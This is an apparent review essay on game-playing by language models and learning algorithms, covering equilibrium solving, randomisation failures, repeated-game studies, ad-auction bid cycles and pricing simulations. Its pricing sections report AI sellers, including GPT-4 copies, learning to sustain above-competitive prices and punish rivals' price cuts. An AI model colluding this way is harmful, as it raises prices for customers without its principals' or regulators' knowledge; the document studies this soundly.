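The untrained model did worse than the simple rule of picking the move with the best worst-case outcome. That rule works well in small games because about two-thirds of random 2×2 zero-sum games have an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

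The models' figures count the best of four attempts, but a player in a real match might have no way to check which attempt is best. On the first attempt alone, the solver-trained model solved 33 per cent of 5×5 games and the reward-trained model solved 21 per cent. Training on the reward was also unreliable. Three runs solved 58, 40 and 14 per cent of 5×5 games, counting the best of four attempts.

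Nie and colleagues distinguish three regimes, in which models recall the answers to famous games, calculate approximate equilibria after training, or fail when each player has around 12 possible moves. The evidence for real calculation is fairly good. Shuffling the rows and columns or rescaling the payoffs barely changed the trained model's scores. The solver-trained model also solved 95 per cent of 12×12 games in which a 3×3 game was hidden among moves no sensible player would choose, compared with about 1 per cent of ordinary 12×12 games. When the extra moves had random payoffs, it solved 6 per cent.

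The third regime is called "output-interface failure" because some of the trained models could not write a valid list of 12 probabilities. Invalid lists were only part of the problem. When Nie and colleagues trained models on games of up to 5×5 and had them write out their working, 93 per cent of answers to 12×12 games were valid, but the models succeeded in only 4 per cent of the games. The study provides little evidence about larger models, because the one it tested, Qwen3-32B, answered in the required format only 8 per cent of the time.

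### A self-play method that teaches nothing

Nie and colleagues rewarded the model for finding both players' strategies instead of making it compete against itself. They had a mathematical reason to avoid one obvious form of self-play.

The researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. To turn this into self-play, a programmer might score each answer once as the row player and once as the column player, then put all the scores into one group.

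Suppose *G* answers earn *r*₁, ..., *r*_G in the row role. In a zero-sum game, the same answers earn −*r*₁, ..., −*r*_G in the column role, so the group's average is exactly zero. GRPO then divides each score by the group's standard deviation, σ. Answer *yₖ* therefore gets a weight of *rₖ*/σ from one role and −*rₖ*/σ from the other. Both weights multiply the same term, the direction of change that makes *yₖ* more likely:

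(*rₖ*/σ)∇log π(*yₖ*) + (−*rₖ*/σ)∇log π(*yₖ*) = 0

Here π(*yₖ*) is the probability that the model writes the answer *yₖ*. If two answers earn 0.6 and −0.2, for example, σ is 0.447 and the first answer gets weights of +1.34 and −1.34. The weights cancel exactly in every batch, so more data wouldn't help. GRPO often includes a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point, but that term contains no information about the game.

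The proof rules out only training programs in which one answer fills both roles. In the self-play that Li and colleagues used to train a model on newly designed games, each side learns in turn while the program holds the other side's moves fixed. The two sides' scores still always average zero, but their moves are separate outputs, so the training adjustments don't have to cancel.

### Choosing at random

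A model can calculate the right probabilities and still fail to choose according to them. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gives a genetics example in which a fragment of DNA could belong in either of two places. In all 100 runs, the model calculated that it should choose place A 40 per cent of the time, but all five models tested almost never chose A. As the correct probability of choosing A rose, their choices jumped from nearly always B to nearly always A.

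GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same jump in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 gave less regular responses that were also wrong. The problem has persisted in the newer models that replaced these.

In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the economist Joshua Foster tested three newer commercial models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open ones. In his game, the row player wins if both players make the same choice, and otherwise the column player wins. One of the row player's prizes varies. The table shows the prizes in dollars when that prize is largest relative to the others.

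| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Row: bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium the row player still chooses top half the time, even though the $80 prize makes top look attractive. The column player's prizes haven't changed, so any other mix by the row player would give the column player a reason to favour one side. The column player chooses left less often than before, one-eighth of the time.

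With reasoning switched on, all six models chose the top row in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. People in a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt chose it 96 per cent of the time. A column player who knew this could always choose the right column and earn at least $19.50 per round on average, compared with $15 at equilibrium. The row player would then average at most $10.50, compared with $18.75 at equilibrium.

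When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either move, some models almost always chose the move listed first in the prompt. Each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360 replies when playing as the row player. Because Foster had listed each move first in half the prompts, these models' choices split almost evenly between top and bottom. They appeared to randomise correctly, but anyone who could see the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice.

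Foster also removed the opponent and told the models what probabilities to use, from 1 to 99 per cent. None followed them reliably without help. Showing a model its previous choices didn't solve the problem, although *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which a record of past samples made models more accurate. Access to a random number generator helped a lot, but even with one, most models remained exploitable in the game, because a generator can't correct a model's choice of the wrong probabilities.

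### Predicting without responding

Foster's models made each choice in a fresh conversation, so they had no opponent to learn about. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play ten rounds at a time and showed them the full record of play. They tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all now obsolete, on 144 games in which each player chooses between two moves.

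GPT-4 had the highest average score and did especially well in games like the prisoner's dilemma. But when its partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since defecting is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again.

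GPT-4 failed more clearly in a coordination game. Two players each choose football or ballet and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. GPT-4 was the first player, and its partner alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose football every time and averaged 5 points per round, but it could have averaged 8.5 by following its partner's pattern.

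When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on. When it predicted moves in the same game between two other players, it was right from the third. They then asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, and it began to alternate from the fifth round. In games with 195 human participants, the same prompt improved coordination and raised people's scores in the football game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased cooperation but had no clear effect on people's scores.

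An opponent with a slightly more complicated habit is a better test of pattern detection. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used two simple bots in a version of rock-paper-scissors that gives extra points for beating scissors with rock. The first bot repeats its throw after a win, and after a loss it switches to the throw that beats its last one. The second repeats its throw after a loss, and after a win it switches to the throw that its last one beats.

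On average, the models lost to the second bot, while people beat it. This bot should be very easy to exploit, because a player who beats it once can win every later round by repeating the same throw.

| Player | Wins minus losses, first bot | Wins minus losses, second bot |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Six models (average) | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
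| Claude 3.7 | +6.0 | +0.7 |

The models could have succeeded against the first bot without detecting its rule. A player that always switches to the throw that beats its own last throw would, after beating this bot once, win every later round without looking at the bot's throws. Against the second bot, the same habit would produce alternating wins and losses. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, had the worst result against the second bot, so extra reasoning did not guarantee better detection. Newer models have replaced all six.

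### Second-guessing an opponent who adapts

Zheng and colleagues' two bots looked only at the last round. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used bots that reasoned to different depths in 40-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. The bots ranged from level 0, which doesn't model the player, to level 2. As with the levels in the penny-matching program, the best reply is to reason exactly one level deeper than the bot.

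GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek's chat model against every bot. Its score rose by about 0.06 points per round for each extra level of bot sophistication, while people's scores fell by about 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict the bot's throw before choosing its own halved its decline but didn't raise its overall score.

Sohail and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate how deeply each player was reasoning. GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above the bot, whichever bot it faced. DeepSeek and people did this clearly against level 0, partly against level 1 and not at all against level 2. But the method couldn't identify a dominant belief in 45 per cent of rounds, and players who more often reasoned at the right depth did not score significantly higher. GPT-5 had a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them,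 so its advantage over people partly reflects a better memory.

The second game lasted 150 rounds. The player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, and the computer was an employer who chose whether to inspect. The employee wants to work only when the employer inspects, and the employer wants to inspect only when the employee shirks, so the game is close to matching pennies. The computer tracked the player's choices and also accounted for how its own choices affected the player's expectations.

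With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent, which made both easy to predict. Asking the models for a prediction first changed this, and every model tested both ways earned more when it predicted first.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |
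| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | no different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |

GPT-5, which reasons without a special prompt, earned 26.6. Its payoff and GPT-4.1's higher one were not significantly different from people's.

Gemini earned much more even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so better prediction can't be the whole explanation. Making a new prediction every round also gave the models a reason to change moves, and groups that switched more often tended to earn more. The prompt may have helped mainly by making the models harder to outguess. Sohail and colleagues collected these results between August and October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

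### Too short to show a cycle

An experiment has to last several cycles to distinguish settled play from cycling. When two players used fictitious play in matching pennies, the first full cycle ended after 13 rounds, the second after 57 and the third after 133. At that pace, Akata and colleagues' ten-round games would have ended before the first cycle was complete, and Zheng and colleagues' 50-round matches between models would have ended before the second was.

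Those matches showed that many models weren't choosing independently from a fixed mix. In 63 of 126 model runs, a standard statistical test found that the next throw depended on whether the model had just won, lost or tied. If the throws had been independent, a test with the usual 5 per cent threshold would have found this in about six runs. People showed the same dependence in 36 of 90 cases. But a fixed rule, such as repeating a throw after a win, can produce this dependence, so it doesn't show whether the rule was still changing.

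The 150-round game was long enough for three such cycles, but the opponent was an algorithm with fixed settings. Kang's matches between copies of one model lasted at least 200 rounds, but every game had an equilibrium in which no player had to randomize. None of these experiments had two language models play that long in a game where both had to be unpredictable.

The way researchers run the models can also determine the result in advance. Sohail and colleagues set every model except GPT-5 to choose its most likely reply each time, and showed it only the last ten rounds. Suppose two models played matching pennies against each other under these conditions, and their replies were exactly reproducible. Each round has four possible results, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ten-round records. Eventually a record would recur, and the models would then repeat the same pair of moves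 or the same cycle of moves forever, so they could never settle on a mixed strategy.

For models that do choose partly at random, a single match doesn't reveal the probability of each move, because it shows only one move per round. Researchers could measure those probabilities by stopping a match at several points and asking the model for its next move many times, with the same record of play each time. Collecting 40 replies to each prompt, as Foster did, would give each probability to within about 15 percentage points, and 400 replies would narrow that to about five. Probabilities that stayed the same from round 200 to round 1,000 would be evidence of settled play, while a cycle would show up as a regular rise and fall.

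## Do competing algorithms in real markets settle down?

Online markets provide long records of play, which the experiments with language models lack. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied bids from Overture, a company that auctioned advertising space next to search results. Their data cover 1,000 of its top keywords from June 2002 to June 2003. For most keywords and most of the year, bids rose a cent at a time, collapsed and started to rise again.

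### Bids that climb and collapse

In Overture's first-price auction, the highest bidder got the top position and paid its own bid whenever someone clicked on its advertisement. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B, and the lowest allowed bid is $0.05. If A bids $0.60, B takes the top position with $0.61. A would lose money by bidding higher, so it drops to $0.05 and keeps the second position for much less. B then needs only $0.06 to stay on top, so it lowers its bid to that. A can now take the top position with $0.07, and the bids start rising again.

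Some advertisers left this work to a program, which they gave the most they would pay for a click. It raised the bid by a cent whenever that would win a better position, and lowered the bid whenever it could do so without losing position. Like the one-throw predictor in rock-paper-scissors, it countered the rival's last move as if the rival would repeat it. When two advertisers used such programs on the same keyword, a chart of their bids showed a sawtooth pattern.

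The advertiser who valued the top position most held it only about half the time. The cycle could also reduce Overture's revenue. With only one position for sale in the example, the price would have averaged about $0.33, halfway between $0.05 and $0.60. An auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid would have brought in $0.60.

Google and Yahoo, which bought Overture in 2003, moved to second-price rules of this kind. The top advertiser automatically pays the next-highest bid, so it no longer saves money by lowering its own. When several positions are for sale, though, an advertiser can still gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it if a lower position is cheap enough.

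Edelman and Ostrovsky therefore proposed the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each advertiser for what its presence costs the others. Suppose the second position gets 78 clicks for every 100 in the top one. Without the $0.80 advertiser, the $0.60 advertiser would move up and gain 22 clicks, worth $13.20 to it. So the $0.80 advertiser pays $13.20 for its 100 clicks, or about 13 cents each. Within a single auction, no advertiser can gain by misreporting what a click is worth to it.

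They estimated that this rule would have raised revenue by about 7 per cent for keywords that averaged at least ten bidders, but lowered it by about a third for the average keyword. They assumed that a click was worth no more to an advertiser than its highest bid of the week, so both figures are lower bounds.

In 2005, researchers checked the ad rankings for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. The same advertiser typically stayed on top for only 14 minutes, although Travelocity held first place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. These changes suggest that bidders were still reacting to one another, but the researchers couldn't see the bids, so they couldn't prove that bids moved in cycles.

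Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, also used bids from a second-price auction. They compared one keyword on Yahoo in 2002 with one on the Chinese search engine Baidu in 2009. On Yahoo, bids rose about 17 times before each collapse, and a cycle took about 29 hours. On Baidu, they rose about seven times, and a cycle took about eight hours.

Zhang and Feng explain how bids in a second-price auction can cycle. If one advertiser bids $5 and another bids $3, the second can raise its bid to $4 at no cost to itself and make the first pay a dollar more per click. Once the top position becomes too expensive, the first advertiser drops to the minimum and bids start rising again. This happens only if a click is worth similar amounts to both, since otherwise the advertiser who values it more keeps the top position. The explanation also assumes that advertisers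 want to raise a rival's costs when doing so is free, as well as maximise their own profit. Because they studied one keyword from each company, Zhang and Feng couldn't fully rule out other causes, such as changes in demand.

Pricing rules can also keep pushing prices up without cycling. An earlier version of *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), a simulation study of pricing programs, describes two Amazon sellers of a biology textbook in 2011. Each day, one seller's program set its price 25 per cent above the other's, and the other's program matched it. The price reached $23 million. At 25 per cent a day, a $100 book would reach that price in about eight weeks.

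### A price cycle on a small grid

Sellers who undercut each other can produce the same saw-tooth upside down. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and can charge any whole number from 0 to 6. All customers go to the cheaper seller and buy 6 − *p* units at price *p*, so that seller's profit is *p*(6 − *p*). The sellers take turns changing their prices, each undercutting the other by 1 until the price reaches 0. The next seller to move then raises its price to 4.

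| Round | Seller A's price | Seller B's price | Who sells | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A jumps) | 4 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | B | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | B | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 6 (B jumps) | 0 | 4 | A | 0 |

From round 6, the same sequence repeats with the sellers' roles reversed. A seller who faces a price of 0 earns nothing by staying there. A seller who jumps to 4 also earns nothing for two rounds, but this leads the other to raise its price to 3, and the first seller can then charge 2 and earn 8. Each would still rather let the other jump, because the one who waits can charge 3 and earn 9. In a 1988 theory of such cycles by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, sellers at the lowest price therefore decide at random whether to jump or wait.

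The two sellers earn a combined profit of 22 over five rounds of the cycle, or 2.2 each per round. If both always charged 3, the price that maximises their joint profit, each would earn 4.5 per round.

### Programs that learn to price

Klein put two learning programs into this market. They used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given its rival's current price. After trying a price, it calculates a new estimate:

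profit now + 0.95 × profit next round + 0.95² × the best estimate for the position it then faces

Each program updates an entry in its table by adding 70 per cent of the old estimate to 30 per cent of the new one. The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to the prices with the highest estimates in their tables. Like Hagelbarger's machine, they use a record of which replies have worked instead of a separate forecast of the rival.

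Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 rounds each. In 667, the programs ended at a fixed price with profits above those of the cycle in the table, and neither could have gained by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of these, that price maximised joint profit. Most of the other runs ended in cycles. When Klein gave the programs 25 possible prices instead of seven, almost no runs reached an equilibrium and most ended in cycles. The same program always made the costly jump back to a higher price, while the other waited and earned more.

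Averages can hide this variety. Siegieda (2026) repeated Klein's simulations and sorted the results by price pattern. Some runs settled at the monopoly price and some at other high prices, while others kept cycling with a high average. An auctioneer may want bids to settle, but shoppers can be better off if prices don't. In the worked cycle, the lower of the two prices averages 1.2 over five rounds, but it would be 3 in every round if the sellers settled at the monopoly price.

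### Keeping prices high by punishing cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs set their prices at the same moment. In the main set-up, two programs sold slightly different products, chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in each program's table. The measure of collusion was the profit gain:

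Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means the programs compete as fully as economic theory predicts for a single round, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist would. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average gain was always between 0.7 and 0.9. The programs could not communicate, and each was given only its own profit as an objective.

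High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that have learnt badly may not have found that a lower price would earn more. So Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The price war cost the first program 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory couldn't punish price cuts, and their profit gains were small.

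Calvano and colleagues counted a session as converged when each program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Prices could still cycle in a converged session, because a fixed rule can produce changing prices. In their most closely studied set-up, 64 per cent of sessions ended with constant prices, 24 per cent alternated between two pairs of prices and 12 per cent had longer cycles. The profit gain was 86 per cent with constant prices and 79 per cent in the longer cycles.

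In about half the sessions, neither program could have earned more against the other by changing its rule. In the rest, the possible improvement was small, so even a very clever seller could have gained little by exploiting a program that had finished learning. Adding competitors reduced collusion but didn't end it. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two programs to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

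### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a study of German petrol stations between 2016 and 2019, published in 2024 by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. They couldn't see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices. According to Klein, the 2020 version found that adoption raised profit margins only where stations had competitors. Where two competing stations had both adopted the software, margins rose by an average of 28 per cent.

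Margins rose gradually, as one would expect if the programs were slowly learning not to undercut each other. But nobody outside the companies could inspect the software, so the data don't show whether it punished price cuts as the simulated programs did. A higher margin also doesn't show that prices had stopped moving.

Human sellers can also affect the outcome. Werner (2025) had people and algorithms set prices in the same experimental markets. In markets with three firms, algorithms weakened competition when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

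Language models can raise prices much sooner than Q-learning programs. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 act as sellers in a market like Calvano's. In each round, each model received recent prices and profits and its own notes, then set a price. Within 300 rounds, prices rose above the competitive level. The researchers tested two prompts that both told the model to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose less with the one that included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

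Kang cites this experiment and a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues as evidence that results depend on the wording of the prompt and on whether the agents can communicate. Two copies of one model may also coordinate more easily than models from different companies. The experiment does show that a seller, unlike a Q-learning program, needn't learn to collude from scratch.

### Would real firms wait that long?

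*Artificial Collusion*, an analysis of how Q-learning works, objects that these programs learn to collude only on timescales that don't matter to the firms using them. In a typical set-up used by Calvano and colleagues, learning took an average of 850,000 rounds. That is 97 years at one price change an hour, or about 19 months at one a minute. The programs were set to value a dollar in the next round at 95 cents now, so a dollar 100 rounds away is worth less than a cent. A firm that discounted future profits at that rate would have no reason to care about profits after 850,000 rounds.

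Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise well before learning is complete. Klein suggests that firms could train programs in a simulated market first, but the programs would then have to collude with rivals they hadn't trained against. In Calvano's simulations, the prices that programs reached and the way they punished price cuts varied from pair to pair, so programs from separate training runs might misinterpret each other's price cuts. The objection in *Artificial Collusion* also applies, because the simulations assume competing firms are committed to the same learning algorithm.

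Real markets are also less predictable than most simulated ones. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random from round to round, the profit gain fell only from 85 to 80 per cent. Ballestero, in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, added uncertainty to Klein's market and found fixed prices or regular cycles when the uncertainty was modest. When it was large, only price wars remained, though profits were still above the competitive level.

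The simulations show that programs can learn to sustain high prices, but not how often this happens in practice. Regulators can test a program directly by forcing a price cut in a copy of the market, as Calvano and Klein did, and seeing whether the program punishes it.

### When the majority loses

An agent with many competitors may have to predict a crowd instead of a single rival. In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, and they enjoy it only if fewer than 60 turn up. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect 40 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does.

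Arthur simulated people who each had several ways to forecast attendance, such as last week's figure or the average of the past four weeks. Each person used whichever had been most accurate recently. Average attendance soon settled near 60, but the weekly figures kept fluctuating and people kept changing forecasts. When too many relied on the same forecast, it became inaccurate, and they switched to others.

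The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game in 1997, partly as a simple model of trading, where selling can be profitable when most others want to buy. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each player has a few tables, each listing a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides, and uses the table that would have done best so far.

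Suppose 101 players have two tables each. If the tables cover only the last two rounds, there are four possible sequences and so 2⁴ = 16 different tables. The players hold 202 tables between them, so each of the 16 has about 13 copies. When a table does well, many players start using it at once, crowd onto the same side and lose. They waste more chances to win than they would by tossing coins, in which case the number on one side would typically differ from the average of 50.5 by about five.

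When players remember five or six rounds, there are billions of possible prediction tables, so players rarely share one. In simulations, such players spread themselves more evenly than coin-tossers, and more of them win. With much longer memories, they do about as well as coin-tossers. The outcome depends on both how varied the predictors are and how much each remembers. Firms that all buy the same trading program could therefore crowd each other out, even if the program predicts well when only one firm uses it.

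### Giving an agent a false objective

So far, each program has pursued the profit of the firm that runs it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), Kolumbus and Nisan asked whether owners always do best by reporting that profit truthfully to their programs. The programs they studied learn with low regret. In one example, the programs play a version of matching pennies with two larger prizes. The row player's payoff is listed first.

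| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

The programs' play never settles, but its average approaches the equilibrium of the game they have been given. If both owners report their true payoffs, the column program plays left 40 per cent of the time and the row owner earns ⅕ per round on average. If the row owner instead tells the program that the prize for top meeting left is 1 rather than 2, the column program plays left half the time, because that makes the row program's two moves equally good under the reported payoffs. The row owner still receives 2 whenever top meets left, so the average rises to ⅓.

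| Row owner reports | Column owner reports | Row owner earns | Column owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 3 (true) | ⅕ | ⅓ |
| 1 | 3 (true) | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 2 (true) | 1 | ⅕ | ⅖ |
| 1 | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| 3 | ⅓ | ⅕ | ⅓ |

The last row is an equilibrium between the owners, in which neither can gain by changing their report. They earn exactly what they would have earned by reporting honestly, but anyone who inferred the owners' payoffs from the programs' play would get both owners' payoffs wrong. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the owners' equilibrium earnings match those from honest reports in all games of this type with two moves each.

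Lying can also leave both owners worse off. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs ½ to make. If both tell their programs the true cost, each produces ⅙ and earns 1/36. If one firm reports a cost of ⅜ instead, its program produces more, the rival's program cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive, and in equilibrium each reports a cost of ⅖, produces ⅕ and earns only 1/50. Customers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

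In a companion study of auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that learning agents can reverse the usual advice to bidders. In a second-price auction for a single item, a person bidding directly does best to bid what the item is worth to them. But an owner whose program learns to bid against other programs can gain by giving it a false value. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, owners do best to give their programs the true value.

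## What objective does an outguessing system have?

An owner can give a bidding program a false value for a click, so a program's objective may not match its owner's. The cycles in earlier examples suggest, more radically, that a system whose play never settles has no stable objective. If it favours heads now and tails later, it doesn't seem to pursue any goal consistently.

### A fixed payoff behind moving play

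Matching pennies is enough to refute this argument in its simple form. Let *x* and *y* again measure how far the matcher and the mismatcher lean towards heads, from −1 to +1. The matcher's average payoff is *xy*, and a matcher who learns by small steps of size η follows the rule

next *x* = *x* + η*y*

At η = 0.1, the matcher's chance of showing heads eventually swings from almost 0 to almost 1, but the formula *xy* never changes. The matcher moves towards heads when the mismatcher favours heads, and towards tails when the mismatcher favours tails, because its objective is always to match.

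Changing the objective can stop the movement. Suppose a designer reverses the matcher's payoff to −*xy*, so that both players want the coins to differ. The matcher's rule becomes *x* − η*y*, and the mismatcher's rule is still *y* − η*x*. If the matcher starts at 55 per cent heads and the mismatcher at 50 per cent, after 32 rounds the matcher always shows heads, the mismatcher always shows tails, and neither changes again. The new objective is no more stable than the old one, but play settles because the two players' objectives no longer conflict.

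A system's objective can also change without affecting its own play. A bigger prize for matching on heads changes the mismatcher's equilibrium mix but not the matcher's, as in Foster's game with the $80 prize, so someone who watched only the matcher would not notice that its objective had changed.

### "Beat whoever is there"

In a better version of the argument, the payoffs are fixed but don't amount to an objective in the usual sense. A thermostat set to 20 degrees pushes a room towards 20 degrees whether the room starts hot or cold, so we can roughly predict the final temperature from the setting. But we can't predict how often a system will show heads just from knowing that it aims to win at matching pennies. Swapping heads and tails on both coins leaves every payoff the same, so neither side is better in itself, and which one the system shows depends on its opponent.

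An outguessing system's objective matters more when other people have to live with the result. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. If one of them drops to 6, it gets 10. The best response to any quality above 0 is one step lower.

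| Partner | Agent's choice | Quality of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Always chooses 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Has the same payoffs and also responds | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose 0, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning methods to end there. The result would be the same with a finer scale of qualities, where the bonus could be tiny relative to the range. They use the example to show that agents can each be almost perfectly aligned with what people want and still produce the worst possible outcome together. The example also supports the sceptic, because one unchanging objective leads to a quality of 6, 2 or 0 depending on the partner.

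People usually ask about an AI system's objective because they want to know what the system would do to the world. If its objective is to beat whoever is there, they can't predict this until they know the opponent, who may be different tomorrow. The system can follow a stable rule without pursuing a particular outcome, just as a driver can always follow the car in front without having a destination.

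The objective predicts very little, as this objection says, but that doesn't show that there is no objective. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Their example is a chess engine, which prefers winning to losing. A system that plays matching pennies also prefers winning, even though it has no preference between heads and tails.

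In a simple outguessing program, we can point to the line of code that contains the preference. Tian and colleagues' penny-matching program predicts that a person will pick *û*, then plays 1 − *û* to avoid a match. If a programmer changed 1 − *û* to *û*, the same predictor would help the person win. By Fornasiere and colleagues' definition, a predictor trained only to fit its observations has no goal, so the program's whole preference is in the subtraction. A neural network trained as a single unit has no such line to inspect, so we have to infer its objective from its behaviour.

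### How goal-directed is a player?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They choose a possible goal and work out how a system with that goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. They then take the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction does than guessing at random:

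score = average of [log π\*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *d* is the system's choice in situation *s*, *n* is the number of options and π\* is the best of the predictions. For a single decision, π\* gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is that option's expected payoff and β measures competence.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for random guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely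 to be an accident. They mention a variant that makes this mouse's score negative.

We can apply this variant to a matcher who shows whatever side the mismatcher showed last, treating each round as a separate decision.

| Mismatcher | Matcher's result | Score for the goal of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows heads | wins every round | +0.69 |
| Alternates between heads and tails | loses every round | −0.69 |
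| Tosses a fair coin | wins half the rounds | 0 |

An observer who saw only the second match would conclude that the matcher was trying to lose. If the observer combines equal numbers of rounds from all three matches, the score for winning is zero. A system that learns, like Shannon's machine, would soon beat the alternating player too. Its combined score would then be two-thirds of 0.69, or 0.46. Both systems were given the same objective, but winning is a good explanation only of the learner's behaviour across these opponents.

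The fixed matcher gets the maximum score of 0.69 against every opponent for the goal of copying the mismatcher's last coin. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for some goal defined by its own actions. To avoid this, they recommend looking at goals about the system's effects on the world.

An equilibrium player's goal is even harder to infer. A player that chooses at random with equal probabilities always scores zero, so a perfect player of matching pennies appears to have no goal. A player facing a fair coin also scores zero for the goal of winning, because nothing it does changes its chances.

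MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness in a simulated grid with a cliff. The system always took the best route to a target, but its score fell as they made the target area bigger, because more ways of behaving led to success and success was therefore weaker evidence of trying. Beating an opponent who loses to almost everyone is weak evidence for the same reason. The score also depends on which situations a system meets, and they note that two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if an early choice takes them to different places.

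### What payoffs can we infer?

Economists have a related problem, because they can see what advertisers bid but not what a click is worth to each advertiser. They traditionally assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium, and work backwards to the value that would make each bid a best response.

In a game that requires mixed strategies, working backwards can leave almost everything open. Suppose both players in matching pennies toss fair coins, and write *u*(HT) for the matcher's payoff when the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails. The matcher is willing to randomise if heads and tails are equally good on average:

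*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) = *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)
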